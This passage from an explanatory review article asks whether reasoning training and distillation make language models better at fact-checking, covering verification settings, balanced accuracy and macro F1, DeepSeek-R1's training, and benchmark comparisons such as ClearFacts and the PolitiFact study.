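# Do Reasoning Training and Distillation Make Language Models Better Fact-Checkers?

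## How language models check facts, and how reasoning models are made

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether a statement is correct, or whether a given text supports it. Large language models, which write text one word fragment (a "token") at a time, now do much of this work. Fact-checking organisations try them on politicians' statements, members of the public ask chatbots about rumours, and developers use one model to find another's errors. Many current models are reasoning models, which developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long series of intermediate steps before answering. That training brought large gains in mathematics and programming. It is less clear that it should improve fact-checking, because checking a claim often depends more on careful reading, or on a fact the model lacks, than on a long calculation.

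Fact-checking, which researchers call claim verification, means deciding whether a claim is supported by a given document or by what is known about the world. The verdict is the resulting label, such as "supported" or "not supported".

### One claim in three settings

Take the claim "Decaffeinated coffee still contains some caffeine", which is true.

In grounded verification, the model receives a claim and a document, and judges only whether the document supports the claim. For example, if the claim is that decaf coffee contains some caffeine and the document is a café leaflet that says "our process removes 97 per cent of the caffeine", the right verdict is "supported", because the leaflet implies that 3 per cent remains. If the leaflet covers only where the beans grow and how the café roasts them, the right verdict is "not supported", even though the claim is still true. The right verdict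 is also "not supported" if the leaflet wrongly advertises the decaf as entirely free of caffeine.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of errors in reasoning models, distinguishes between factuality, which is whether a claim is correct, and source faithfulness, which is whether the supplied evidence supports it. A model with good general knowledge can fail on the leaflet about roasting because it knows the right fact about coffee and judges the claim by that fact instead of by the leaflet.

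Most work on grounded verification uses only two labels. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims that contradict the document from claims that go beyond it, but then merges the two groups. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) does much the same, because outright contradictions are rare in its data. It defines a checker as a function $M(D, c)$ that returns 1 if the document $D$ supports the claim $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. When there are several documents, a claim counts as supported if at least one of them supports it on its own.

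In closed-book verification, the model gets no document and has to rely on what it learned in training. That is probably enough to check a claim about decaf coffee, but not to check what a cup cost at one particular café last week, however long the model reasons.

In verification with search, the model looks for evidence itself and then judges it. A search on decaf might return both laboratory measurements and the promotional leaflet, so the model has to weigh sources as well as read them. Yu and colleagues point out that a lack of support in the supplied document settles a grounded check, but a failed search does not show that a claim is false. Many systems therefore add the label "not enough information".

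*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models saw the claim alone, could use built-in web search if they had it, or received summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

### Scoring a checker

Test sets seldom hold equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and plain accuracy can then mislead badly. Take 100 claims, of which the documents support 80 and fail to support 20. A checker that returns "supported" every time gets 80 right, an accuracy of 80%, without reading a word. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims:

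$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ is the number of supported claims the checker accepts, and $FN$ is the number it rejects. $TN$ is the number of unsupported claims it rejects, and $FP$ is the number it accepts. The checker that always returns "supported" scores ½(80/80 + 0/20) = 50%, the same as the average score from tossing a coin.

The other common measure, macro F1, starts from precision and recall for each label. Precision $P_k$ is the share of claims given label $k$ that deserve it, and recall $R_k$ is the share of claims deserving label $k$ that get it. For $K$ labels,

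$$F1_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

The same lazy checker has an F1 of 0.89 on "supported" and 0 on "not supported", a label it never returns, so its macro F1 is 0.44. Compare it with a checker that catches 15 of the 20 unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 16 of the 80 supported ones:

| Checker | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
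|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | 80% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Catches 15 of 20, wrongly rejects 16 of 80 | 79% | 77.5% | 0.72 |

The useless checker has the higher plain accuracy. Of the two better measures, only macro F1 changes with the mix of labels. If the second checker kept the same error rates on a test with equal numbers of each kind of claim, its balanced accuracy would stay at 77.5%, but its macro F1 would rise to 0.77. Macro F1 scores from tests with different mixes of labels therefore can't be compared directly.

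Macro F1 extends easily to more than two labels. DeVerna and colleagues used it with PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They also let the models answer "not enough information", but left that label out of the average because PolitiFact has no such rating.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

Reasoning models grew out of a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but theirs also explained that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, models wrote out similar intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, for the new question, without any change to the models themselves.

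The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues also tested one variant in which the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and another in which it gave the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting, which suggests that the benefit came from writing the steps in words before committing to an answer. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains. On problems that take a single step, the gains were tiny or negative. This matters for fact-checking because some claims need several inferences, while others only need the reader to find the right sentence.

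Reinforcement learning turns the habit into part of the model. In this kind of training a model produces many attempts, and the training procedure makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely in future. The best-documented case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers took a model that had learned only to predict text, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where a simple rule or a set of test cases can check the answer. For each question the training ran as follows:

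1. The model wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
2. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The content of the reasoning earned nothing.
3. The procedure compared each reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group, to give an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{G})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{G})}$$

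4. It then adjusted the model so that attempts with a positive advantage became more likely and the others less so, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

$G$ is the size of the group, here 16. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

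During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and words like "wait" and "mistake" became several times more frequent, although nobody had shown the model how to recheck its work. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. Training began with thousands of readable examples, followed by a round of reinforcement learning, supervised training on selected outputs and other data, and more reinforcement learning that also targeted helpfulness and harmlessness. The term "reasoning training" therefore usually refers to a series of training stages.

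DeepSeek-AI compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered from memory, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese counterpart, with 63.7% against 68.0%. The two factual tests measure question answering rather than fact-checking, but the results are a reason not to assume that gains in mathematics carry over equally to factual tasks.

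Distillation, which generally means training one model on the outputs of another, is the cheaper way to make a reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI collected about 800,000 samples and used them to fine-tune (further train) six smaller existing models. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, for which it kept only correct solutions. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of all the samples. The smaller models learn to reproduce the written reasoning token by token, without any reward. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these distilled models did better than its attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement learning. Much of the evidence on fact-checking comes from such distilled models, so it bears directly on imitating a reasoning model's text and only indirectly on reinforcement learning.

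### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The question "does reasoning help?" can refer to at least three different experiments.

One comparison is between a reasoning model and its starting model, the one its developers trained it from. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, its starting model. It also compared a distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, but that match is looser because DeepSeek started from the base version of Qwen, not the instruction-tuned one. The models in such a pair differ in both their parameters and how much they write before giving a verdict.

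Another experiment keeps the parameters fixed and turns the chain of thought on or off, a setting called the thinking mode. In HalluGuard, the 4-billion-parameter verifier that Bergeron and colleagues built, a short command in the prompt makes the model either write its reasoning or go straight to the output. This kind of test isolates the effect of the written steps. It cannot show whether reasoning training was worthwhile, because the model has been through that training in both settings.

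Suppose a hypothetical starting model scores 70, and its reasoning version scores 75 with thinking on and 74 with thinking off. Comparing the two models suggests that reasoning adds five points, while turning thinking on and off in the reasoning version suggests that it adds only one. Both measurements are correct, because four of the five points came from the training and one came from the reasoning steps the model writes before it answers.

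The remaining experiment concerns small specialised verifiers. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write a short rationale and then a verdict for each of about 30,000 pairs of documents and claims. They kept the 24,100 cases where the verdict matched the human label, and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them to do the same. They trained a twin model on the same cases without the rationales. Comparing the two shows whether practice in writing rationales for this particular task helps a small model. These rationales have little to do with the long, general-purpose chains of reasoning that a model learns from mathematics and code, so a result for one should not be assumed to hold for the other.

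### LLM-AggreFact and MiniCheck-7B

Much of the evidence on grounded verification comes from one benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. Each item contains a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The documents include news articles, interviews, city council meetings, Wikipedia passages and web pages. Most of the claims are sentences that language models wrote in summaries or in answers to questions, so the errors are ones that models make in practice. The benchmark leaves out datasets in which researchers planted errors. It treats a partly supported claim as unsupported.

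LLM-AggreFact began with ten datasets. Its public page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, now lists eleven, after the addition of RAGTruth, and the test set holds about 29,300 items. In the original ten, the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% in one set of news summaries to 77% in a set of reasoning steps about general-knowledge questions. ExpertQA, one of the largest, has the same 80/20 split as the example above. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy because this share varies so much. The headline score weights every dataset equally, whatever its size, so a few claims can affect it disproportionately. The set of news summaries with 10% unsupported claims contains 558 items, and half of its score depends on about 56 of them.

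Tang and colleagues developed MiniCheck, a family of verifiers meant to be cheap to run, alongside the benchmark. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls to a model. They estimate that GPT-4 cost $107 to run on the original test set of 13,000 items and their best small model cost 24 cents, with nearly the same accuracy.

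The later and larger MiniCheck-7B is the usual point of comparison in this field. It takes a document and a sentence and returns 1 or 0, along with a probability, without writing out any reasoning first. According to its model card, *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, Bespoke Labs fine-tuned it from InternLM2.5-7B, a Chinese chat model, on only 35,000 examples. Of these, 21,000 came from an existing dataset on whether one text follows from another, and 14,000 were synthetic. The "Llama" in the name refers to the model that generated the synthetic examples.

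The synthetic examples can train a verifier to make inferences without writing them down. In one of Tang and colleagues' two methods, a language model splits a claim into its separate facts. For each fact, it writes two sentences that support the fact only when taken together. It then writes a document that contains all the sentences and so supports the claim. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produces a nearly identical document that normally does not support the claim. A verifier trained on both documents has to combine information across sentences and check every part of a claim, so it can't rely on matching words. Comparing a reasoning model with MiniCheck-7B therefore means comparing written reasoning steps with specialized training that also teaches inference.

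### Three views

One view is that reasoning training makes models better at judging whether a document supports a claim, especially when the check takes several steps. The results of Seo and colleagues lend support to this view. DeVerna and colleagues, who studied political claims, concluded that the verdict depends mainly on the quality of the evidence the model has and that reasoning adds little. A third view is that reasoning introduces new errors, because a model can write down an unsupported premise and then build on it. Yu and colleagues describe this kind of failure in detail.

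## The case that reasoning models judge factual support better

Checking a claim often requires combining several facts from a document and reasoning about them. Suppose the café leaflet gives three figures: an ordinary cup of coffee contains 100 milligrams of caffeine, decaffeination removes 97 per cent of it, and a cup of green tea contains 30 milligrams. The claim is "The decaf contains less caffeine than the green tea". No sentence in the leaflet makes that comparison, so a checker has to find all three figures, work out that 3 milligrams remain in the decaf, and compare 3 with 30. Claims in summaries and chatbot answers often combine several facts in one sentence, with the support for them scattered across the document.

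Small errors add up quickly in such checks. If a supported claim has four parts and a checker confirms each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, it accepts the whole claim only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of the time. Raising its accuracy on each part to 98% raises that figure to 92%.

Reasoning training may improve fact-checking because it rewards similar working habits. In mathematics and programming, overlooking one condition usually makes the final answer wrong, and the attempt receives no reward. Training therefore favours attempts in which the model splits the problem into parts, works through each one and checks its work, much as a careful fact-checker does. A model that answers directly has to do all of this without writing anything down.

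Models' mistakes partly fit this argument. Seo and colleagues identified 68 cases in which a model had clearly reached the wrong verdict. The model missed a detail of the claim in 47% of them, misread the evidence in 37%, and made numerical errors in only 7%. Checking a claim part by part should catch missed details. But the prompt had already told these models to think step by step, so writing out some steps evidently isn't enough. Reasoning training might make the steps more thorough.

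### Two pairs of models on 14 benchmarks

The most direct test is also from Seo and colleagues, who ran 12 general-purpose models and MiniCheck-7B on items from 14 benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks are the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The other three are Hover, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; CoverBench, which draws on nine datasets with awkward formats such as financial tables; and SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts.

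Before the test, a language model discarded claims that nobody could check as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which removed about 42% of the examples. A second filter removed claims that copied the document almost word for word. The final sample had 1,749 items, split about equally between supported and unsupported claims. The tested models therefore judged tidier claims than a fact-checker would see in practice.

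Seo and colleagues then corrected some labels and set aside ambiguous items, leaving a set of 1,590 items called ClearFacts. On this set, Llama 3.3 70B had a macro F1 of 78.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 81.7. Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.2, and its distilled version scored 82.9. These gains amount to very roughly 57 more correct verdicts for Llama and 27 more for Qwen, and some of Qwen's gain could be due to chance.

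Every general model, including the ordinary ones, received a prompt to think step by step. The comparison is therefore between models that reason because they are prompted to and models that have also learned to imitate R1's long chains of thought. If anything, this makes the test harder for the distilled models, because the ordinary models already get any benefit of writing down a few steps.

Some of Qwen's 1.7-point gain could come from differences in its two models' general training. The Llama pair doesn't have this problem, and its gain is larger.

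### Where the gains fall

If reasoning training helps a model combine facts, the largest gains should appear on Hover and CoverBench. The table gives macro F1 for the ordinary model, then the distilled one. In the columns headed "nine examples", the prompt also contained nine worked examples of fact-checking.

| Subset | Llama 70B, no examples | Qwen 32B, no examples | Llama 70B, nine examples | Qwen 32B, nine examples |
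|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact (11 datasets) | 77.7 → 81.7 | 81.8 → 84.3 | 86.8 → 87.9 | 86.3 → 88.2 |
| CoverBench | 72.2 → 78.5 | 76.3 → 77.0 | 75.0 → 78.2 | 73.1 → 78.5 |
| Hover | 78.1 → 80.4 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 83.3 → 85.3 | 81.8 → 82.5 |
| SciFact | 93.3 → 92.2 | 92.1 → 94.4 | 92.1 → 91.0 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

The SciFact scores with nine examples use the original labels, and all the other scores use the cleaned ones. Cleaning removed only one ambiguous item from SciFact, so the difference matters little.

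Without examples, the prediction holds only for the distilled Llama on CoverBench, where it gained 6.3 points, more than on any other subset. It gained 2.3 points on Hover, which most directly tests combining facts, less than on the supposedly easier LLM-AggreFact datasets. The distilled Qwen barely improved on either hard subset, and most of its advantage came from LLM-AggreFact.

Even there the gains were uneven. The distilled Llama beat the ordinary one on 10 of the 11 datasets, but the distilled Qwen did so on only five. Compared with the ordinary Qwen, it scored 10.5 points higher on ClaimVerify, a set of claims from AI search engines, and 8 points lower on a set of dialogue summaries. Each of these datasets has only about 90 items after cleaning, so a few verdicts can move a score by several points. Qwen's overall improvement looks more like a mix of gains and losses with a positive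 net result than a general improvement in reading.

Adding examples to the prompt changes the results. Seo and colleagues wrote three examples for each of three labels ("attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory") and used the same nine for every model. They also instructed the model to mark which statements it had extracted from the document, which it had inferred and where it had reached its conclusion. The model was to reject a claim if any part of it was missing from the document, whereas under the prompt without examples it could accept claims that the document strongly implied. Any change in the scores therefore reflects the instructions as well as the examples.

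With examples in the prompt, the ordinary Llama's score on the LLM-AggreFact datasets rose by 9.1 points, from 77.7 to 86.8. Distillation added only 4 points without the examples and 1.1 with them. Over the whole cleaned set, the new prompt raised the ordinary Qwen from 81.2 to 83.9, above the distilled Qwen without examples. Four other sets of examples, made in the same way, gave scores between 83.5 and 84.7, so the result didn't depend on which set was used. A better description of the task therefore provided much of the improvement that distillation did, without the extra training.

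The distilled models kept their lead on CoverBench, though, which looks like the best evidence for reasoning training. With examples, the distilled Llama led by 3.2 points and the distilled Qwen by 5.4. Qwen's gap was wider partly because the ordinary model's score fell from 76.3 to 73.1. Seo and colleagues suggest that their examples could not cover the variety of tables and other formats in CoverBench. That would explain why examples helped less here than elsewhere, and a model practiced in working through unfamiliar problems plausibly copes better when the examples don't fit.

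On SciFact, by contrast, both distilled models scored lower than their ordinary counterparts when the prompt included examples, by 1.1 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen. The distilled Qwen had scored 93.3 on the original labels without examples, so its score fell 4.6 points with the new prompt. SciFact contributed only 90 items, which makes each verdict worth about 1.1 points and the gap between the two Qwen models about two verdicts. The claims were probably already easy for all four models, since each scored above 92 without examples, leaving little for extra reasoning to fix.

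The best result in the test came from a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, which scored 85.4 without examples and 88.7 with them. But GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from the same company, rose from 83.3 to 87.3. Seo and colleagues had used GPT-4o to find the labels that needed correcting, which may have inflated its score.

### How relabelling put the reasoning models ahead of MiniCheck

On the original labels, none of these reasoning models beat the small specialised verifier. MiniCheck-7B scored 73.4, against 72.7 for o1, 70.8 for the distilled Qwen and 69.7 for the distilled Llama. After cleaning, MiniCheck-7B scored 81.2 and all three had overtaken it. How the cleaning worked therefore matters a good deal:

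1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict and an explanation for every item. For 40% of the items, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini assessed the explanations for completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness. Seo and colleagues kept only the items that passed on all three counts, which left 344.
3. Two people, from a group of five of the paper's authors, read each remaining item together with the model's reasoning. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. An item took about four minutes.
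4. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they treated the original label as wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they put the error down to the model. They classed everything else as ambiguous, after a second look at cases where one of them might simply have slipped.

Seo and colleagues found 117 mislabelled items, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors. They corrected the mislabelled items and moved the ambiguous ones to a separate set, GrayFacts.

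Some items are clearly ambiguous. In one, a bookmaker had posted an offensive tweet, and its spokesperson told reporters it was a joke and no offence was meant. The claim was that the company had apologised. In another, the document listed a phonetic symbol and the claim referred to the Spanish letter ñ, which represents the same sound. Whether the document supports that claim depends on how much outside knowledge a checker may use. Removing such items makes sense if the aim is to measure clear mistakes.

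The cleaning raised the scores of the large general models more than MiniCheck-7B's, but it did not particularly favour reasoning models. MiniCheck-7B gained 7.8 points from the new labels, while the ordinary and distilled Llama gained 11.2 and 12.0, and the ordinary and distilled Qwen gained 12.3 and 12.1. Distillation's benefit changed little, going from 2.8 points to 3.6 for Llama and from 1.9 to 1.7 for Qwen. So anyone who distrusts the relabelling can still accept that distillation helped these two models, but their ranking against MiniCheck-7B depends more on the new labels.

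There is good reason to distrust that ranking. Inspectors reviewed an item only if at least one of four general-purpose language models had disagreed with its label. If the human label was wrong and all four models made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed. If MiniCheck-7B gave the right verdict on such an item, it was marked wrong, because its disagreement could not trigger an inspection. The inspectors also saw a model's argument before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but warned them not to trust it fully. This may have biased the corrected labels towards large language models' readings of the documents.

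Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking. Excluding them does not remove the problem entirely, since o1 comes from the same company as two of them. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that errors may remain among the items they didn't inspect, although their preliminary checks suggested there were few. In a fairer check, people would have relabeled a random sample of all 1,749 items without seeing any model's answer.

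The scores on GrayFacts show how strongly the selection of items affected results. Measured against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 and the distilled Llama 11.1, both far below random guessing, while MiniCheck-7B scored 30.9. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous claims. They may be right, but the selection also lowered scores, because items entered GrayFacts only after a large model had disagreed with the label. The scores therefore can't show that o1 is bad at ambiguous claims or that MiniCheck-7B is good at them.

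Model size also complicates the comparison with MiniCheck-7B. On the LLM-AggreFact datasets, MiniCheck-7B scored 86.7, higher than both distilled models when they were prompted without examples. It fell behind overall mainly because of CoverBench, where it scored 60.0 and the distilled models scored 77.0 and 78.5. But Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model of about the same size, scored 60.1 on CoverBench even when told to think step by step, while the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 72.2. So most of the gap on tables and structured data seems to come from the number of parameters. Seo and colleagues responded by training a small verifier, ClearCheck, on examples that need several steps.

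### Turning the reasoning on and off in one model

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the written reasoning steps alone by turning thinking mode on and off in five Alibaba Qwen3 models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters.

In their closed-book verification test, the model reads a passage and decides whether it contains a hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement. It may answer "uncertain" for half a point. One set of passages, HaluReal, comes from Wikipedia and question-answering datasets, and a language model has changed names, dates or other details in some of them. The other set, HaluFake, consists of encyclopaedia-style entries about people, places and things that don't exist.

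On HaluReal, thinking helped the models find and correct false details. One passage linked Samsung's television service to the webOS operating system. With thinking on, the model identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as Samsung's, and it marked the error. In another passage, where everything was true, thinking stopped the model from marking an error that wasn't there. The five Qwen3 models started low, scoring between 53% and 63% on the Chinese half of HaluReal in the main comparison of 14 models. Answering "uncertain" every time would score 50%.

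These examples show that thinking can also help a model recall facts it learned in training, a benefit that the argument about splitting claims leaves out. The model had learned the right fact about webOS but didn't use it when it answered immediately. Writing about the passage first gave it a chance to recall the fact. This can help only when the model has learned the fact, and web search generally improved the same models' results more than thinking did.

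On HaluFake, thinking mode made the models more decisive. They answered "uncertain" less often, and they recognised more of the invented entries. Qiu and colleagues read this as growing confidence. The scoring makes it hard to say whether judgement improved too. Every entry in HaluFake is an invention, so a checker that calls everything false gets a perfect score:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP + 0.5\,U}{TP + FN + U}$$

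Here $TP$ is the number of invented entries that the model calls hallucinated, $FN$ is the number it accepts, and $U$ is the number it calls uncertain. Changing an answer from "uncertain" to "hallucinated" always gains half a point, whatever the reason. In the main comparison, the smallest Qwen3 model had a recall of 95.9% on the English half of HaluFake but an accuracy of only 53.8% on the English half of HaluReal, roughly what one would expect from a model that calls nearly everything false. The HaluReal result is better evidence for reasoning because that set also contains true passages, which a model that calls too much false would get wrong.

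### Comparisons in which reasoning models gain little or lose

Results from other pairs of models are less encouraging. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model set to high effort, judged whether summaries were faithful to their source texts. Across four datasets with human labels, GPT-4o had slightly higher average balanced accuracy with each of three prompts: 73.0% against 72.1%, 76.6% against 75.0%, and 77.4% against 76.2%. The two are separate models of unknown size, so the result is weak evidence about what reasoning training does to a given model. But it shows that reasoning models don't always have an overall advantage on grounded verification.

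The results differ by dataset, in a way that favours reasoning more than the averages do. On summaries of council meetings, GPT-4o led by about 6 points or more with every prompt. On FaithBench, a set of summaries on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, o3-mini led every time, by 0.8 to 2.9 points. When Tamber and colleagues showed each model nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on their errors, o3-mini reached 84.0% on FaithBench and GPT-4o reached 79.5%. GPT-4o was one of the detectors whose disagreements were used to select the FaithBench articles, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, the wider gap suggests that the reasoning model made better use of detailed notes on similar cases, much as the distilled models in the earlier test did best on CoverBench.

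The difference was clearer on scientific claims. For *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues collected 138 claims from fact-checking sites and science news, and reserved 15 as examples for prompts. Five models first judged whether each claim was true from memory alone. They then read the abstract of a research paper and decided whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. Curtis and colleagues tried seven prompts for this second task: one without examples, three with one to three solved examples, and three that added written reasoning to the examples. The macro F1 scores below cover all three labels.

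| Model | Type | From memory, accuracy | With abstract, no examples, macro F1 | With abstract, best of seven prompts, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 85% | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 84% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 90% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 81% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 81% | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, came last when judging claims from memory, where both leaned towards calling claims false. They also came last when given an abstract, once each model had its best prompt. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the five models, overtook them after seeing three examples with written reasoning. The test can't show whether reasoning training made o1 and R1 worse, because it doesn't include the models they started from. The sample is also small, and choosing the best of seven prompts adds some luck to the scores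 in the last column. But the reasoning models showed no sign of the predicted advantage, even when they had the evidence in the abstract.

Written reasoning in the examples helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a great deal. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 0.65 without examples to 0.79 with a single worked example. Such examples helped o1 much less, and it did best with solved examples that contained no reasoning. These results support the idea that working through a claim in steps is useful. They also suggest that an ordinary model can get much of the benefit from its prompt, as the ordinary Llama did with nine examples.

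The most closely matched models outside the distilled pairs are DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, tested both, along with 14 other models, on a complete fact-checking procedure. The claims came from Hover and FEVEROUS, two datasets whose claims take several steps to check. The model split each claim into smaller claims, read a search result and listed the relevant evidence, then wrote a justification and a verdict of "support" or "refute".

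A panel of four language models compared the work of two models at a time, without judging their own. Lin and colleagues turned the results into ratings like those in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that the panel prefers model $a$ to model $b$:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

R1 had an overall rating of 1,128 and V3 had 934, which implies that the panel would prefer R1's work about three times in four. R1 also rated well above V3 for splitting claims (1,096 against 969), gathering evidence (1,130 against 924) and giving sound justifications (1,132 against 939). Reasoning training should improve these skills if the argument is right. Yet R1's verdicts were correct 55.1% of the time and V3's 55.8%, a difference too small to separate them on a little over 200 claims for each model.

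R1 may have scored higher than V3 because the panel rewarded work that looked thorough. V3 was one of the four judges, though it did not vote on its own answers. In a check on 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human experts 75% of the time. That is decent agreement, but the judges could still share a bias toward long, detailed explanations. R1's largest lead over V3 was on informativeness, the criterion where extra detail is most likely to raise the score.

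The procedure may also have limited how much better reasoning could help. The only outside evidence either model received was the title and short extract of the top Google result for the whole claim, so any other fact had to come from memory. Even if R1 divided a claim into the right parts, it might have had no way to check some of them.

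## The case that evidence matters and reasoning adds little

A model can reason only about information it remembers from training or has in its context. On this view, most fact-checking failures happen because the decisive fact is in neither place, so the model has to guess however long it reasons. DeVerna and colleagues argue that the main limit on language models is "whether they have access to the right information in the first place", not how they reason over it.

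Some simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model has the decisive evidence for a share $p$ of claims. It judges those claims correctly with probability $a$ and the rest with probability $g$:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,g$$

With $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $g = 0.4$, accuracy is 65%. Better reasoning that raised $a$ to 0.95 would add 2.5 points, while better search that raised $p$ to 0.8 would add 15.

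This assumes that reasoning affects only $a$. A model that reasons well might also choose better searches, which would raise $p$, or recall more of what it learned in training, which would raise $g$. Because $p$ multiplies any gain in $a$, reasoning should matter more as the evidence improves.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's six ratings

The main support for this view comes from DeVerna and colleagues' test of models on PolitiFact claims from 2007 to 2024. Each model rated the same 6,137 claims under two conditions. In one it was given only the claim and its speaker, and in the other it was also given the six summaries of PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim. The table gives macro F1 over the six ratings, on a scale of 0 to 1, where random guessing would score about 0.16.

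| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
| GPT-4o → o3-mini | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.25 → 0.31 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.88 → 0.88 |

DeVerna and colleagues report an average gain of 0.06 from reasoning, but that average covers only the three pairs in which the reasoning model did better. Across all four pairs, the average gain is 0.04, with results ranging from a loss of 0.03 for Gemini to a gain of 0.12 for o1. In the DeepSeek pair, which is the best matched, R1 rated 31% of the claims correctly and V3 rated 26%, a difference of about 300 claims. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but R1 was still wrong more than two thirds of the time.

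Evidence made a far larger difference. With web search, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.76 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.23 to 0.57. The summaries brought every model in the table to about 0.9 and raised scores by an average of 233% across all the models and settings. That average is high in large part because the starting scores were low. GPT-4o's rise from 0.26 to 0.90 is a 241% increase, while the search version's rise from 0.76 to 0.92 is only a 21% increase.

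### Reading the evidence or copying the rating

The summaries contained the answer. GPT-3.5 received each PolitiFact article with its rating and summarised the article's conclusion and supporting facts. DeVerna and colleagues then added the rating to the end of the summary. For 98% of claims, the six summaries that the tested model received included the one of PolitiFact's article on that claim.

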